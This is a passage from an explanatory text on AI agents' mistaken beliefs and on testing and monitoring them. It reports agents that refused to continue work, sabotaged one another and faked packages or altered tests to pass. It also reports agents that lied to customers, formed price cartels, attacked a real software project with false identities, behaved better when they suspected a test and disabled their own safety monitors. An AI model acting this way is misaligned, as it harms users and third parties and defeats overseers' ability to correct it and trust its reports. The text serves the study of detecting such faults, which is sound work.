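Modern agents have developed similar suspicions without being designed to. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents a simulated vending machine to run. Each agent started with $500, paid $2 a day to keep the machine in place, and ordered stock by email from suppliers. Another language model wrote the suppliers' replies. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of about $2,218 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task, but it sold nothing in its worst run.

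The shortest Sonnet run lasted about 18 simulated days. The agent thought its first orders had arrived when they were still on the way, so its attempts to stock the machine failed. It wrote urgent emails to executives, announced it was closing the business, and then noticed it was still being charged the $2 fee. It reported this to the FBI as an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". When the software prompted it to carry on, it refused, saying the business was dead and only the police could deal with the matter.

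A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, wrongly concluded that a supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. The goods had arrived, but Haiku had checked its stock only once, before the delivery. It emailed the supplier daily with threats of legal action, shortened the deadline from 30 days to one second, and at one point demanded $30,926.50 for an order that had cost $272.50.

The word "paranoia" in The Decoder's headline, *As a virtual vending machine manager, AI swings from business smarts to paranoia*, fits the Haiku agent. The agent believed there was fraud without good evidence, grew more convinced when the supplier replied, and acted on the belief for weeks. The word also fits the Sonnet agent's belief in a crime well. Other breakdowns in the benchmark had nothing to do with hostility. In one run, OpenAI's o3-mini began describing its actions in words instead of calling its tools, and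 made no further progress for about 1,300 messages.

Backlund and Petersson traced many of these failures to one small misunderstanding. Suppliers' confirmations gave an expected delivery date, and the agent assumed on the morning of that date that the goods had arrived, though they often came later in the day. A person would have waited or looked again. In the worked example, Haiku was missing the explanation "the goods came after I checked", and Sonnet was missing "this is the fee I have been paying all along". Without these, fraud and theft were among the few explanations left.

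A full memory does not seem to explain the breakdowns. The agents could see only the last 30,000 tokens of their history, and the researchers compared the day sales stopped with the day this window filled up. The correlation across nine models was only 0.167. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its window was full. Nine averages are weak evidence, and in a later podcast interview Backlund still named very full context windows as a main lesson of the benchmark. The contents of the window may have mattered more than how full it was. An agent that has written ten emails about a theft rereads them whenever it chooses its next step, just as Priya's agent rereads its own sentence about Tom.

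Andon Labs, Backlund and Petersson's company, then worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a real shop under the name Claudius. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator and some baskets in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to Anthropic, on 31 March 2025 Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius replied irritably and threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed the contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. In the morning it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and red tie. When staff objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, it sent a series of alarmed emails to Anthropic's security team.

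Claudius recovered when it noticed that it was April Fool's Day. It recorded a meeting with security that never took place, wrote that someone had modified it as a joke to believe it was a person, and went back to work. The explanation that ended the episode was false, and whatever had led Claudius to invent Sarah was presumably still there. Anthropic does not know what set the episode off, but points out that the set-up involved some deception, because Claudius had been told its messages were emails when they went through Slack. That would have given an agent some grounds for thinking that people were misleading it, but not for inventing a colleague.

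In the interview, published as Latent Space's *Reality*, Backlund agrees that later models seldom break down as Sonnet 3.5 did. The founders of Andon Labs report that current models always last the full simulated year in the benchmark's second version, though they still expect a competent person to earn far more than the models do.

A different problem has appeared in its place. The founders found that Anthropic's models from Claude Opus 4.6 onwards lied to customers and formed price cartels with competing agents. In one case, Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund, reasoned that every dollar mattered, and never paid. Latent Space's guests saw almost none of this in models from OpenAI and Google, though they say those models may be better at hiding it. The misconduct stopped when an agent's prompt said that its score depended only on ethics.

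None of this is paranoia, because the agent that kept the refund understood its situation and a cartel requires some trust among its members. If the founders are right, better models have largely stopped making the false inferences, but some now harm people while holding accurate beliefs.

### Three agents and one program

An agent running a vending machine rarely has to deal with colleagues who have their own instructions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment that is much closer to the example of the vanishing rows. Anthropic had already seen similar behaviour in real use.

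Anthropic asked three copies of the same model to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different language. None of them knew at first that the others existed. All three could change the machine the program ran on, so each kept finding that something had replaced its work. Anthropic watched them for four hours and ran 120 such episodes for each model.

The agents were getting in one another's way because their orders conflicted, but agents of every model quickly assumed that the others were doing it on purpose and responded with sabotage. They disabled one another's accounts, ran programs that kept shutting down their rivals' processes, and disguised their own code as another agent's.

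Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. The rest never settled. Most episodes with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or did not settle. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce.

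In the successful episodes, the agents recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. Many then removed their malicious code, left written apologies and asked for a human to step in. These agents had jumped to a conclusion and acted on it, but evidence could still change their minds, so they did not meet the second condition for paranoia. The agents that continued to escalate came closer to meeting it. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept escalating because they repeatedly failed to consider the others' goals, which is consistent with a missing explanation. The experiment did not measure how likely the agents initially thought hostility was, so a high prior could also have contributed. Telling the agents at the start that others may have different orders would help to distinguish these two causes.

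Sabotage alone does not prove paranoia. One Mythos Preview agent considered cutting off the others' access while noting that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues". It understood who they were, but was tempted because it foresaw an endless fight that would leave the program unusable. An agent's mistaken suspicion of its rivals can also become correct within an hour. Once it starts shutting down their processes, they have real evidence of an attack, and their retaliation then seems to confirm its suspicion. An investigator who read only the last hour of the record might conclude that every agent had been right to defend itself.

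The 98% figure also needs qualification because it is based on how episodes ended. In some of them, a Mythos 5 agent first won by force and only later restored the others' access. On a system with real customers, the damage might have been done before the truce. A truce also doesn't guarantee that users get what they asked for. In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents held a speed contest between the programming languages, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. The agent working in Rust had looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust.

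Using copies of one model probably made matters worse. Anthropic found that agents built on the same model often make the same choice even when they have many options. In another of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave a new branch of their code the same name. If one copy tends to mistake a colleague for an enemy, the others are likely to do the same, so asking a second copy for its opinion is a poor check. Similarly, a vote among three identical computers doesn't catch a fault in the program they all run.

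### Why turning up trust does not help

Agents can also trust too much, so instructing or training a suspicious agent to be more trusting could make it easy to deceive. Within weeks of its quarrel with its supplier, Claudius let customers talk it into discount codes and gave away a tungsten cube. When a later version held a vote on a name for its new manager agent, one participant persuaded it that every Apple employee had voted for his suggestion, and it credited him with about 164,000 votes.

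Anthropic measured this kind of gullibility with a game. A listener made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, in a world it could not observe. It relied on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest scout, but nobody warned the listener that a scout might be unreliable. At higher lying rates, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

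A second experiment tested the opposite weakness. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, while each of the decisive facts was known to only one member. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents reached the right majority in about 85% of 400 episodes, but groups of the other models did so in only 17 to 36%, worse than tossing a coin. To choose correctly, a group needs the informed member to speak up and the others to listen. Anthropic compares the result with human groups, which also tend to discuss what everybody already knows.

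Anthropic argues that no single trust setting can fix both problems, because making agents more sceptical of liars also makes them more sceptical of a lone colleague who is right. Arithmetic supports this. If a listener assumes that every speaker is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, each speaker shifts the odds by a factor of 4.

- Two honest scouts contradict one liar. The odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the honest scouts, and the listener gets it right.
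- Three group members favour the wrong option, and one favours the right one. The odds are 16 to 1 for the wrong option.

With trust set at 60%, the odds shrink to 1.5 to 1 and 2.25 to 1, but the listener makes the same two choices. The listener would side with the lone member only if it assumed that speakers are wrong more often than right, and then it would also believe the liar. In both cases one speaker disagrees with the rest, so a rule that only counts the speakers on each side cannot distinguish the two cases.

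The listener can do better by asking where each claim comes from. The three group members all rely on the same shared facts, so they should count as one source, with odds of 4 to 1 for their option. If the fourth member's information can be checked and the listener becomes 99% sure of it, that gives odds of 99 to 1 for the right option. Combining the two leaves the right option ahead by about 25 to 1. This method doesn't help the liar, because his claims fail the check.

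Mythos 5 did best in both experiments, which a change in general trust would not explain. It presumably judges each source more on its own merits than the older models do. People also get help from institutions. In Anthropic's examples, courts discount the testimony of interested parties but protect a lone witness, and the threat of a bad reputation discourages deception. Agents mostly lack these supports, since they have no reputation to lose and the colleagues they meet will not remember them. Some of these supports are easy to provide in an office. Priya's company could record whose figures turned out to be right, let the agent look up who has been told to do what, and require it to ask the person concerned before reporting anyone or locking them out.

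## What tests before release can and cannot show

Before the agent starts work, Priya's company could test whether it would report Tom without asking him first. The company could build a copy of the office with an invented Tom who asks for more time, run the agent there a few hundred times and read the records. This is called behavioural testing. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, explains how alignment tests differ from capability tests. A capability test measures what a model can do, while an alignment test has to determine whether the model will misbehave when it has the opportunity.

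### Knowing the right answer

Every test needs an oracle, the testers' word for whatever determines if the observed behaviour is correct. A calculator can be the oracle for a program that adds up sales figures, but when an agent has just received Tom's request for time, someone must know which response would be right, and there may be several. Huo and colleagues call this the oracle problem and consider it especially acute for agents, because a test has to accept all legitimate responses and still catch real failures.

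Checking only the result makes a test easier but can miss important differences in how the agent reached it. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, compare two negotiators who win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. In Priya's office, a complete table on Friday could mean that Tom agreed to release his figures or that the agent took them from his old mail. Cherep and colleagues want testers to systematically change an agent's surroundings and observe how its actions change.

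Such changes can partly replace an oracle. In metamorphic testing, the tester checks a relation between two runs instead of judging either one alone. The tester doesn't need to know the ideal response to Tom to know that it should stay the same if he is renamed Anna. If the agent complains about Tom in 20% of runs and about Anna in 2%, something is wrong. But an agent that is equally unfair to both would pass this test.

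Testers also have no accepted way to tell when they have tested an agent enough. For a conventional program, they can count how many lines of code the tests have run. Huo and colleagues found no comparable standard for agents, so each project relies on its own judgement.

### Tasks with no honest solution

Testers can also avoid the oracle problem by giving the agent a task with no honest solution. Any reported success must then come from a shortcut, so the tester doesn't need to know what the best response looks like.

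*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026), a student report from Uppsala University, applied this to agents that prepare software projects to run on a new machine. Matter built four small projects, each needing a package the agent could not legitimately obtain. One package, for example, was on a private server for which the agent had no password. The project's tests could pass only if the agent wrote a fake package or altered the tests.

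In the main experiment, an agent called SetupX cheated in all 16 runs when its prompt contained no rule against fakes. With such a rule in the prompt, it cheated in 15 of 24. Putting the same rule in the project's documentation made little difference, with cheating in 21 of 24 runs. Many agents never opened the file. In another project, SetupX needed a secret key, so it invented one and changed the test's expected answer to match. The software running the agents recorded most of the faked set-ups as successes.

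A simpler agent that Matter built no longer cheated once it had both a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem. Two models cheated in none of 16 runs under these conditions. This suggests that some agents cheat partly because they have no acceptable way to fail.

A test that sets an impossible task catches only agents that claim success. An agent that gives up passes, even if it would treat Tom badly in an ordinary week. Sixteen clean runs are also weak evidence, as a short calculation shows.

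### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails in a proportion *p* of its runs, and that the runs are independent. The probability of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests would be less than 5%.

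For 16 clean runs, the exact upper limit on the failure rate is 17%, and for 10,000 it is 0.03%. At a million runs a day, a 0.03% failure rate would mean 300 failures a day. The agent's actual rate may be far lower, but 10,000 clean runs are too few to show that.

Even this limit depends on the runs being independent. If the 10,000 tests are 100 scenarios run 100 times each, and runs of the same scenario tend to end the same way, the evidence is closer to 100 independent trials than to 10,000. The limit is then about 3%, or 30,000 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the oracle catches every failure.

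In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered systems that may fail only about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine and 340 years on a thousand. Butler and Finelli also rejected design diversity as a way round the problem, because showing that separately written versions fail independently would take a similarly infeasible amount of testing.

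Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They reasoned that if someone with no prior view of a program's reliability sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, they should give it only about even odds of lasting another 1,000. Other evidence, such as good development methods or the record of similar products, can improve these odds, but Littlewood and Strigini found such evidence far too weak to justify a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

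An office agent doesn't need the reliability of an aircraft, and its developers can run thousands of copies at once. If tasks are short, three million clean runs are feasible and would indicate a failure rate below one in a million. At a million runs a day, however, that still allows about one failure a day. Lowering that limit to one failure in about three years would take three billion clean runs. Retraining also changes the weights, so strictly speaking the count starts again with each new version.

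### Forecasting failures that no test has seen

If each message is tried only once, counting failures usually can't distinguish a message that makes an agent misbehave once in 500 attempts from one that never does. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this difference in probability to forecast failures. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model's response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Then they study how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of queries increases.

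Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*. According to extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maxima, the far end of many distributions takes one of a few standard shapes. For the shape they assume, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls in a straight line as ψ rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

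In practice, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln *p* for the worst query by the same factor. Suppose that Priya's company tests 1,000 messages and finds that the worst message in 100 has a 0.01% chance of making the agent report a colleague without asking, while the worst in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. The value of −ln *p* then falls from 9.21 to 6.91, which is three quarters of what it was. The forecast multiplies it by three quarters again for each further tenfold increase in messages.

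| Number of messages | −ln *p* for the worst one | Probability that it triggers a report |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.91 | 5% |

Someone who tried each of the 1,000 messages once would almost certainly have seen no failure.

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the worst query among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they give developers false confidence. Across all their settings, the method underestimated the worst query's risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve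 to all the scores.

They then tried misaligned actions, which are closer to Priya's problem. They generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions for a Claude model and gave it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 on questions where none of the tested instructions had made the misaligned answer the more likely one. This larger error is more relevant because developers most need forecasts for these questions. A model may also act differently in the middle of a job than it does when answering multiple-choice questions.

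The assumption most likely to fail is that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues varied the number of queries but not their kind. If the company tests its agent in quiet weeks, the line it fits will be of little use for predicting the agent's behaviour in the last week of the financial year, when people are late and short-tempered. People who want to make an agent misbehave will also adapt their messages to it. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast during use, which would help with gradual changes.

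Another obstacle is that measuring small probabilities takes many samples. *Importance sampling* reduces the number needed, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses it to estimate the risk for one query at a time. The method alters a model's activations to create an unsafe version that misbehaves more often, samples responses from that version, and then corrects for the alteration. For example, if 10% of the unsafe version's responses are harmful and the original model is 10,000 times less likely to produce each of them, the original's rate of harmful responses is about 1 in 100,000.

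In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. If one prompt in ten reaches the first level of severity, one in ten of those reaches the next, and so on, the fourth level has a probability of 1 in 10,000, but no stage requires finding anything rarer than one in ten. They estimated the risk of extremely long responses with as few as 200 evaluations. Such methods reduce the number of tests needed but don't make the tests more realistic. The researchers assembled their prompts mathematically from a model's vocabulary, and they warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

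### Auditing by conversation

Writing thousands of realistic scenarios by hand would take too long, so developers have a second model write much of the material. In Petri, a tool Anthropic has released publicly, a person writes a short description of a situation. The second model, called the auditor, then plays the user, invents the results of the agent's tool calls and adapts its next message to what the agent does. A third model scores the transcript. Bloom, another such tool, starts from a behaviour instead of a situation. It generates scenarios that might bring out that behaviour and, as Eshra and colleagues describe, measures how often it occurs and how severe it is.

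AISI used Petri after an incident in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project during a test of its hacking ability. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether this was a one-off. Each challenge had a permitted target, and the agent started with a summary of failed attempts to reach it. The researchers recorded whether it then attacked an outsider. Anthropic ran similar scenarios with its in-house version of Petri. Both tested these four Claude models:

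| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Anthropic: at least one severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Mythos 5 did worst in both sets of tests, but their results for Opus 5 and for Mythos 5.1 differ by a factor of 30 or more. This is partly because the tests count different things. Anthropic's figure includes faking an identity, for example, which can happen well before any code is delivered. Anthropic also warns that its auditor tries to provoke misconduct, and that nobody knows how often the same conditions occur in real use. So these percentages can show that a behaviour exists and help to compare models under the same test, but multiplying them by a million daily runs would not give a meaningful estimate of how many incidents to expect.

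Two models can also score zero on the same test for different reasons. Neither OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nor Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's test. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack if the attack were easier.

Automated audits are also limited by which situations people think to test. Anthropic audited Mythos 5 before release without finding misconduct this severe. It later explained that its tests had never included a hacking exercise that looked partly real and partly simulated and had no permitted solution. It has since added one, which will help if a future incident is similar.

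### When the agent suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is an agent's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. It makes test results a less reliable guide to how the agent will behave in use, because the agent may act differently when it doesn't think it is being tested.

Suppose an agent fails in 1% of the runs it believes are real and in none of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of the tests and never mistakes real work for a test, the measured failure rate is 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate. If it recognises every test, 10,000 test runs will show no failures, and the rule of three will give an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate, about 33 times lower than the true rate. More tests of the same kind would lower this limit further, even though the true rate would still be 1%.

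A test can also overestimate misconduct, because an agent that thinks its surroundings are simulated may feel free to do things it would not do to real people. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish this belief from the suspicion of being tested, which may make an agent behave better and so lead the test to underestimate misconduct.

In AISI's simulated challenges, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards, it identified the purpose in 45% of its answers. Anthropic's newer models attacked less but suspected a test much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is real. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs and stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. They were fabricated, but the attacks were still outside its instructions.

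Researchers can try to remove a model's awareness that it is being tested, then repeat the test. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an example. Anthropic identified patterns in the model's activations that represented the idea of being in an artificial test, then suppressed them while the model worked. Misbehaviour increased in some of the tests, so at least part of the model's good conduct had depended on recognising that it was being tested. Anthropic reported that the model still compared well with its predecessors. The method is uncertain because suppressing a pattern may disturb other behaviour, and researchers can only suppress the patterns they have found.

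In a 2026 investigation, AISI researchers returned to the point just before Mythos 5 attacked the real project and edited the summary of the agent's earlier work, adding statements and clues that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the agent continue with simulated tools or asked it about the maintainer. After about four edits, it usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when allowed to continue, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

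Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in conditions where, if asked, they answered that an attack would harm real people. An agent's answers are therefore an unreliable way to predict what it will do.

Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. It often cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which a human programmer could just as well have written. All the invalid reasons the researchers identified supported the conclusion that let the attack continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that it comes from training that favours completing tasks, but they lack the training data to confirm this. The belief persists despite contrary evidence, much as a paranoid belief does. However, changing what the agent says about the maintainer doesn't change what it does, so the belief may be more of an excuse than a cause.

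In Anthropic's simulated hacking challenges, the models took severely harmful actions only when they had treated at least part of the situation as fake. Järviniemi and colleagues advise against dismissing these results on the grounds that the situation was indeed fake, and the July incident supports their advice. An agent that harms people whenever it decides they are simulated is dangerous if it can mistake real people for simulated ones.

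### Three releases and tests

The outcome of testing also depends on what people do with the results. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and encouraging their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of the episode, reports that standard tests had looked good and that users in a trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific launch test for sycophancy and relied on the favourable results.

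The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes weakened the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. The trial's measure of success was part of the problem, because measuring whether users like a model will not reliably catch one that has learned to please them. The testers judged this update more accurately than the trial did, but they did not quantify their doubts.

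Anthropic made a comparable decision with Mythos 5. It trained two versions, the second without some early training tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released it because employees found it much more usable. The company now thinks that leaving out those tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's misconduct. The slightly worse test results were a warning, but too weak to outweigh the clear gain in usability.

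AISI's runs in July 2026 were meant to measure hacking ability. Agents running on seven models attempted a challenge 122 times, with open internet access and the developers' safety filters switched off. Across 10 of these runs, they took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. This happened in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and one of the 35 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst run, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and created false identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

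AISI had not expected behaviour this severe, and the evaluation itself did not reveal it. Staff read the records after the institute's general security monitoring detected unusual network traffic. The rate of 10 in 122 is an unreliable guide to other settings because some prompts wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed, and because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

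Researchers disagree about how much the incident reveals about the models. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks talk of agents "going rogue" risks hiding the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, says that developers have enormous incentives to prevent such behaviour and still haven't managed it. Mitchell is right that AISI's set-up made the attacks possible, but the set-up cannot be the whole explanation. Some agents went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended, and AISI's later simulations reproduced the behaviour in several models.

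Reuters (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI could act on this without knowing the exact failure rate, because a few clear failures can be enough to justify a delay. Justifying a release is harder, and even thousands of clean runs may not be enough.

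The decision will be harder if a later version passes after OpenAI has trained it against the same tests, because the model may have learned either to stay within its scope or to recognise the tests. New tests not used in training would help to tell which, provided the model doesn't recognise them too.

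## Signs of a fault inside a running agent

Suppose the agent passes its tests and starts work in Priya's office with a fault that the tests missed. Her company then has to notice the fault while the agent is running, preferably before a complaint about Tom goes out. The company's engineers can compare the agent with another system, read the record of its actions, ask it what it did, or measure its activations, but each of these methods misses some faults.

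### Comparison with another system

A company running an agent could give the same job to a second system and look into every case where the two disagree. This doesn't require knowing the right answer in advance, but it misses cases where both systems make the same mistake.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested engineers' hope that separately written programs would rarely share mistakes. At two universities, 27 students each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They all worked from the same specification and did not discuss it with one another. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program they had checked very thoroughly.

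Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once. One program failed on 323 inputs, and a program from the other university failed on every one of those too. Comparing the two programs' answers would have detected these failures only where their wrong answers differed.

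The students seem to have had trouble with the same difficult parts. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero.

Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of misdescribing it. The original paper covered one small problem and concluded that separate versions may be less reliable together than the theory predicts, not that they are useless. In about four fifths of the failures it recorded, only one program was wrong and the other 26 were right, so a comparison would have exposed the error.

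Cost used to be a major obstacle to writing several versions, but language models have reduced it so much that people are experimenting with the idea again, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). However, copies of one model are a weaker check than the students' programs were. The students made the same mistakes despite their different educations, and the copies have identical weights, differing only in their contexts and in the random choice of tokens. A second copy can catch an error caused by an unlucky token choice, but it is unlikely to catch a tendency that comes from the weights. A model from another developer is a better check, although it may have been trained on much of the same text.

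### The record of actions

Many companies use a second model, called a judge, to read agents' records and flag misconduct, but a judge can miss a fault that nobody has described to it. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair known faults in real software projects. A set-up mistake left the official repair in a project's stored history, and an agent retrieved it with `git log`, a command that lists past changes. When the researchers showed this action to Claude Opus 4.6, the model called it "a routine investigation step". It flagged the action as a problem after they described the shortcut to it.

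This is a single example, and the judge's first verdict was understandable. Programmers read a project's history for good reasons every day, and doing so was wrong here only because the history happened to contain the answer.

Zhong and colleagues built Hodoscope, a tool that looks for unusual behaviour without a list of known faults. It needs records from at least two groups, such as two models doing the same tasks.

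1. The software splits each record into single actions, such as a search or an edit.
2. A language model summarises each action and its likely purpose in about 20 words. It leaves out the names of files and projects, so that the same kind of action gets nearly the same summary everywhere.
3. Another model converts each summary into a list of numbers, from which the software draws a flat map with similar actions close together.
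4. At each point on the map, the software takes the density of one group's actions and subtracts the average density of the other groups' actions. A person then reads a few actions from the places where the difference is largest.

Priya's company could compare this month's version of its agent with last month's. If searches of colleagues' old mail have risen from 0.1% of the agent's actions to 3%, that part of the map will stand out, even though nobody had thought to forbid such searches. Someone still has to decide whether the searches are a fault, since the new version may just have more old mail to deal with.

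The tool has found at least one previously unreported problem. In Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite code that the testers have removed, one model's map showed an unusual cluster of actions involving the project's history. The original code was still stored there, and the model was copying it. After the test's maintainers fixed this, that model's score fell from 50% to 18.8%, and four others lost about 12 points each.

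Hodoscope also reduces how much a reviewer has to read. On three collections of records, a reviewer following its suggested order reached a confirmed case of misconduct within about four actions on average, compared with about 6, 29 and 91 actions when reading at random. The reduction was greatest in the collection where misconduct was rarest, at 1.1% of actions.

The method depends on a difference between groups. If last month's agent searched old mail just as often, the searches won't stand out, and an agent that wrongly reports a colleague once a year produces too few cases to form a cluster. A company still needs judges for such cases, and it can add the examples that Hodoscope finds to their instructions, though this doesn't always help. When Zhong and colleagues gave judges six examples of cheating, GPT-4.1 caught more of it, but GPT-5.4-mini's detection rate fell from 86% to 58% at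 a 5% false alarm rate. They suspect that the examples made the stronger judge focus too narrowly on particular patterns.

Some signs of trouble may be general enough to recognise without prior examples. Experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) favoured output patterns, such as an agent doing far more than its task requires. An agent in Priya's office would show this sign if she asked for three sales figures and it compiled a history of Tom's late replies. Nobody has yet validated this sign on real cases of agents escaping control.

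A record is useful only if someone keeps it and the agent can't interfere with it. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its task and tried to conceal something. No agent on the list effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. But CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two newer cases in which agents interfered with monitoring. One agent, told not to send messages on the company's chat app, took this as permission to switch off alerts meant for the security team. Another removed its own monitor while copying code. OpenAI does not yet know whether the agents were overzealous or tend to evade monitoring. Either way, the monitor should run where the agent has no permission to change it.

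### The agent's own account and its activations

Priya can also ask the agent what it did and why. But agents have misreported their own conduct, and one that wrongly believes Tom is obstructing the work will give an honest but incorrect answer.

Engineers can use an agent's activations to check its answer without relying on its words. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the agent from its activations. To train one, engineers run texts with and without the property through the model and store the activations. They then look for a direction that separates the two sets of activations, and measure how far new activations lie along it.

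Suppose a model has only two activations. Their values are (0.9, 0.2) when it processes a short exchange in which an AI denies being helpful, and (0.3, 0.4) when the AI says it is helpful. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives the direction (0.6, −0.2). If a new request produces the activations (1.0, 0.1), its score is 0.6 × 1.0 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. A request with activations (0.2, 0.5) scores 0.02. With the threshold at 0.3, only the first request raises an alarm. Real probes do the same with thousands of activations, and most are fitted to many more than two examples.

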